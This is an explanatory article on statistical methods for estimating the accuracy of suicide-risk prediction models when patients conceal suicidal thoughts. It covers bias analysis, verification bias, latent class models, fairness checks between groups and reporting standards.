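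*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) uses a similar idea to train models, with an AUC estimate that accounts for each person's estimated chance of having a label. The researchers tested how much errors in those estimated chances matter by adding random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.15. Performance tended to fall as the noise increased, but the method often still worked well. Real errors are likely to reduce performance more. If a survey misses most of the concealment among older men, for example, the estimates for older men will all be wrong in the same direction, so the errors won't average out.

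### When nobody knows the disclosure rate

The table of assumed disclosure rates is a simple case of quantitative bias analysis, in which researchers recalculate a result under different assumptions about the errors in their data. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions, including trying a range of values, as the table does, and tipping-point analysis, which finds the value that would change a decision. Suppose a clinic will use the model only if at least 25% of flagged patients have suicidal thoughts. Since the measured figure is 15.4%, the model qualifies if *c* is below about 62% (15.4 ÷ 25).

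In probabilistic bias analysis, the researcher chooses a distribution for *c* and draws from it at random many times. If every value between 0.3 and 0.8 is equally likely, the middle 95% of the resulting positive predictive values run from 19.5% to 49.2%. That range is no more reliable than the choice of 0.3 and 0.8. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues caution that an interval from this kind of simulation can't necessarily be interpreted directly as a probability about the truth.

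They found 17 publicly available tools for such analyses, in the statistics programs R and Stata and on the web. But few handle misclassified categories, such as a false "no", and many require specialist knowledge. They also cite a review of 565 medical studies, of which 44% mentioned measurement error. Only 7% of those, or about 3% of all the studies, investigated or corrected it.

In *Addressing Measurement Error in Random Forests Using Quantitative Bias Analysis*, Jiang, Gradus and colleagues (2021) applied quantitative bias analysis to random forests, machine-learning models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Using a US national survey of mental disorders from 2001 to 2003, they examined how errors in categorical predictors affected the forests' accuracy and the apparent importance of each predictor. They then simulated data for which they knew the correct results. They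 found that errors could distort both the models' measured performance and the predictors' apparent importance, and that bias analysis could recover the correct results.

If many people falsely deny past suicidal thoughts, the question about them will look less useful than it is, and a developer who keeps only the most important predictors might drop it. To correct for this, a researcher could change some "no" answers to "yes", retrain the forest, and repeat the process many times. The share changed should be higher among people who later attempt suicide, because more of their "no" answers are likely to be false. Suppose 60% of them have had suicidal thoughts, compared with 10% of others, and half of those with such thoughts in each group hide them. Then 43% of the "no" answers are false among people who later attempt suicide (30 of 70), compared with about 5% among the rest (5 of 95).

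A simulation can show that bias analysis works when the assumed error rates are right, but not what those rates are for suicidal thoughts.

*COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes two R packages for regression with misclassified yes-or-no variables. One example corrects predictions of pretrial failure, such as missing a court date. The corrected predictions had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for an existing risk tool's recommendations. But the test included only released defendants, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. Suicide researchers face a similar problem if they check only the patients a model has flagged.

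### Interviewing some patients again

Researchers can interview some patients again, with stronger confidentiality than the clinic offered, instead of assuming a value for *c*. They need to choose people at random from both flagged and unflagged patients, because interviewing only flagged patients can show how many flags are right but not how many people the model missed.

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of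 58% (35 of 60).

The correction scales each group up to its full size. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans (two-thirds) and 50 among the 400 normal scans (an eighth). Sensitivity is therefore 57% (67 of 117), and specificity is 91%.

The corrected sensitivity depends on a few people. It would have been 77% if the biopsies had found 2 cancers after a normal scan instead of 5, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study with 5,000 participants, a true AUC of 0.75, and a definitive check for only 10% of participants, mostly those with high scores. The corrected AUC was right on average, but 95% of the estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. The simulated study was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the check.

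A study of suicidal thoughts could have the same problem, because few unflagged patients have such thoughts. Suppose researchers interview 400 of the 2,600 flagged patients in the example and 400 of the 7,400 unflagged ones, and everyone answers honestly. Each flagged interviewee represents 6.5 patients and each unflagged one represents 18.5. The researchers should find suicidal thoughts in about 123 of the flagged and 11 of the unflagged interviewees, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. But they could easily find 5 or 17 among the unflagged by chance, which would make sensitivity appear to be 90% or 72%. With 2,000 unflagged interviewees, the range would narrow to roughly 76% to 84%.

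*Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) adapts a method that resamples the checked patients to remove the bias. The method more often draws patients who had a low chance of being checked. Like the simpler correction, it assumes that this chance depends only on recorded information, such as the model's score.

Refusals can make this assumption false. If half of the people with suicidal thoughts decline the second interview and everyone else accepts, the estimated positive predictive value in the example falls from 31% to 18%. Sensitivity barely changes (82% instead of 80%), because the same share of people with suicidal thoughts is missing from the flagged and unflagged groups. Sensitivity would change more if the people the model missed were the most likely to decline.

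### Combining several imperfect measures

Latent class models estimate accuracy without treating any measure as the truth. They assume that people belong to one of two unseen groups, here those with and without suicidal thoughts, and look for the group sizes and error rates that best explain the pattern of answers. With three measures, for example, the chance of three "yes" answers is

π × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ × *Se*₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂) × (1 − *Sp*₃),

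where π is the share of people with suicidal thoughts and *Se* and *Sp* are each measure's sensitivity and specificity. Three yes-or-no measures produce eight patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to 100%. That leaves seven independent numbers, exactly enough to estimate the seven unknowns, and nothing to check the model with.

The formula assumes that the measures' errors are independent among people in the same group. Concealment breaks that assumption, as it does in weak supervision. If nobody says "yes" by mistake and half of the people with suicidal thoughts deny them on every measure, the answers match those from a population in which half as many people have such thoughts and nobody denies them on every measure. The model would fit perfectly but estimate half the true share.

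More elaborate models allow for dependence between measures. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used a model in which some infected people are harder to detect than others on several tests. In simulations with five tests, models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased results. Treating one test as perfect when its sensitivity was 65% made the specificity of the other tests look at least 10% too low. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

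But the data may not show what kind of dependence to allow for. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that its models greatly reduced the errors when the researchers specified which tests were related. It cites earlier work showing that common checks of a model's fit don't reliably identify those relationships. When the program selected them automatically, it did reasonably well if the tests were related only among people with the disease, or only among those without it. Concealment is such a case, since only people with suicidal thoughts can conceal them. Still, no choice of dependence can distinguish someone who always hides suicidal thoughts from someone who has none, because both say "no" every time.

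Latent class models can also overestimate how common suicidal thoughts are. In Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues' study of New York outpatients, 97 patients reported suicidal intent to a research assistant, 60 to a clinician and only 16 to both. If every report were true and the two measures were independent, about 364 of the 780 patients (97 × 60 ÷ 16) would have had suicidal intent. That estimate is hard to believe, and differences in wording and timing may explain much of the disagreement between the two measures.

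A measure that doesn't depend on the person's willingness to talk would help, just as laboratories can supplement a culture with antibody tests. A parent's or partner's account is perhaps the nearest equivalent for suicidal thoughts, but many people hide these thoughts from family too.

### Testing against later attempts

Among patients who said "no", researchers can also compare what share of flagged and unflagged patients later attempt suicide. This comparison doesn't require *c*, but it depends on how well records capture attempts. *A systematic review of validated suicide outcome classification in observational studies* reports that an older set of diagnosis codes had a sensitivity of 2% to 19% for attempts, although 83% to 100% of the coded attempts were real. Chart review had a sensitivity of 19% to 80%.

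If the codes miss the same share of attempts among flagged and unflagged patients, the ratio of the two groups' attempt rates stays right on average. Suppose 2% of the 2,200 flagged patients who said "no" attempt suicide, compared with 0.2% of the 7,300 unflagged ones, or about 44 attempts and 15. If the codes record a tenth of these, researchers will see about four attempts in the first group and one or two in the second, so they will need far more patients to estimate the ratio. If flagged patients use hospitals more, and the codes record a fifth of their attempts but still only a tenth of the others', the ratio will appear to be 20 instead of 10.

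Suicide labels taken from death records can also be incomplete. *Ascertaining the validity of suicide data* found that the odds of a death being classified as suicide were about a quarter as high when opioids were involved (odds ratio 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.32). Many opioid deaths are accidents, so this doesn't prove that officials missed suicides. After a bias analysis, the estimate was about the same, but the range was wider (0.07 to 0.32). If some of the opioid deaths not classified as suicides were in fact suicides, a model's correct predictions for those people would be counted as false positives.

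As in the Norwegian follow-up, a higher attempt rate among flagged patients wouldn't show that they had been hiding anything.

### Checking groups separately

Comparing the AUC between groups can miss bias. In one of the simulations by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, the AUC in the underserved group was 0.71 whether the model was trained on flawed diagnoses or perfect ones. The AUC in the reference group was 0.65, so a hospital that compared only these figures would think the model worked better for the underserved group. But when the model was trained on flawed diagnoses, the underserved group had 1.33 true cases for every case the model predicted, compared with 0.99 when the diagnoses were perfect.

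With self-report labels, a calibration check needs an estimate of each group's disclosure rate. In the example with groups A and B, researchers could confidentially interview 500 people from each group who had said "no". If everyone answered honestly in the interviews, they would find about 21 hidden positives in group A and 41 in group B. The estimated disclosure rates would be 60% (roughly 51% to 72%) for group A and 20% (16% to 26%) for group B. These rates are clearly different despite the small numbers.

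Disclosure can also differ between groups in the second interview. If only half of the hidden positives in group B disclosed their suicidal thoughts in that interview, the researchers would estimate the group's disclosure rate at 33% instead of 20% and underestimate the gap between groups. Using interviewers whom people in group B trust might reduce this error.

Some models fail such checks. Yates Coley's team found large racial differences in two models of suicide death, and Coley says in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* that health systems should "pause before implementing" models that don't pass.

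### Responding to people at risk

In a confidential interview, some people will disclose suicidal thoughts that they haven't told their clinic about. Researchers who know their names have a duty to help anyone in immediate danger, but some people will hide their thoughts again if they expect disclosure to lead to a phone call, as Knorr and Ammerman's participants described.

An interview can still be useful when safety measures prevent it from being fully confidential. Suppose the researchers could interview everyone in the 10,000-patient example who had said "no", and 80% of the hidden positives answered honestly. The estimated positive predictive value would be 27.7%, close to the true 30.8%. If only half answered honestly, it would be 23.1%, still closer than the 15.4% measured against the clinic's form. Researchers can tell participants exactly which answers would lead to contact, limit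 these to signs of immediate danger, and give everyone details of a crisis line.

Another option is an anonymous survey with a code on each form, like the stickers that Murdoch and colleagues used. The code would show only whether the model flagged the person and what they told the clinic. This takes four codes, and in the example 100 patients would share the rarest one. Researchers could then calculate the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value without knowing who gave which answer. They should tell participants what the code means, since people might otherwise think it could be used to trace them.

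Because the answers are anonymous, no one can follow up with a person who reports suicidal thoughts, though a separate slip could let people ask for a call. For patients at high risk, an identified interview with a clear safety plan would probably be better.

### What a study should report about its labels

Readers can't judge a model's accuracy unless they know how its labels came about. A study that uses self-report labels should state:

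- the exact question, the period it covered, who asked it, and whether the answer went into a named record
- what the team or clinic told people would happen after a "yes"
- how many people nobody asked, how many refused or left the answer blank, and how the researchers coded them
- any estimate of *c*, where it came from, and how it differs between groups
- the model's accuracy against the original labels and across a plausible range of *c*
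- whether the test data included anyone known to have hidden suicidal thoughts, and how many of them the model flagged.

The question's specificity belongs there too, since some "yes" answers are mistaken, as Millner and colleagues found.

A short version for the example might read: "Of the patients the model flagged, 15% reported suicidal thoughts on a named clinic form. If 30% to 80% of patients with such thoughts reported them, and disclosure was unrelated to the model's score, between 19% and 51% of flagged patients had suicidal thoughts. We did not measure disclosure separately by age, sex or race."
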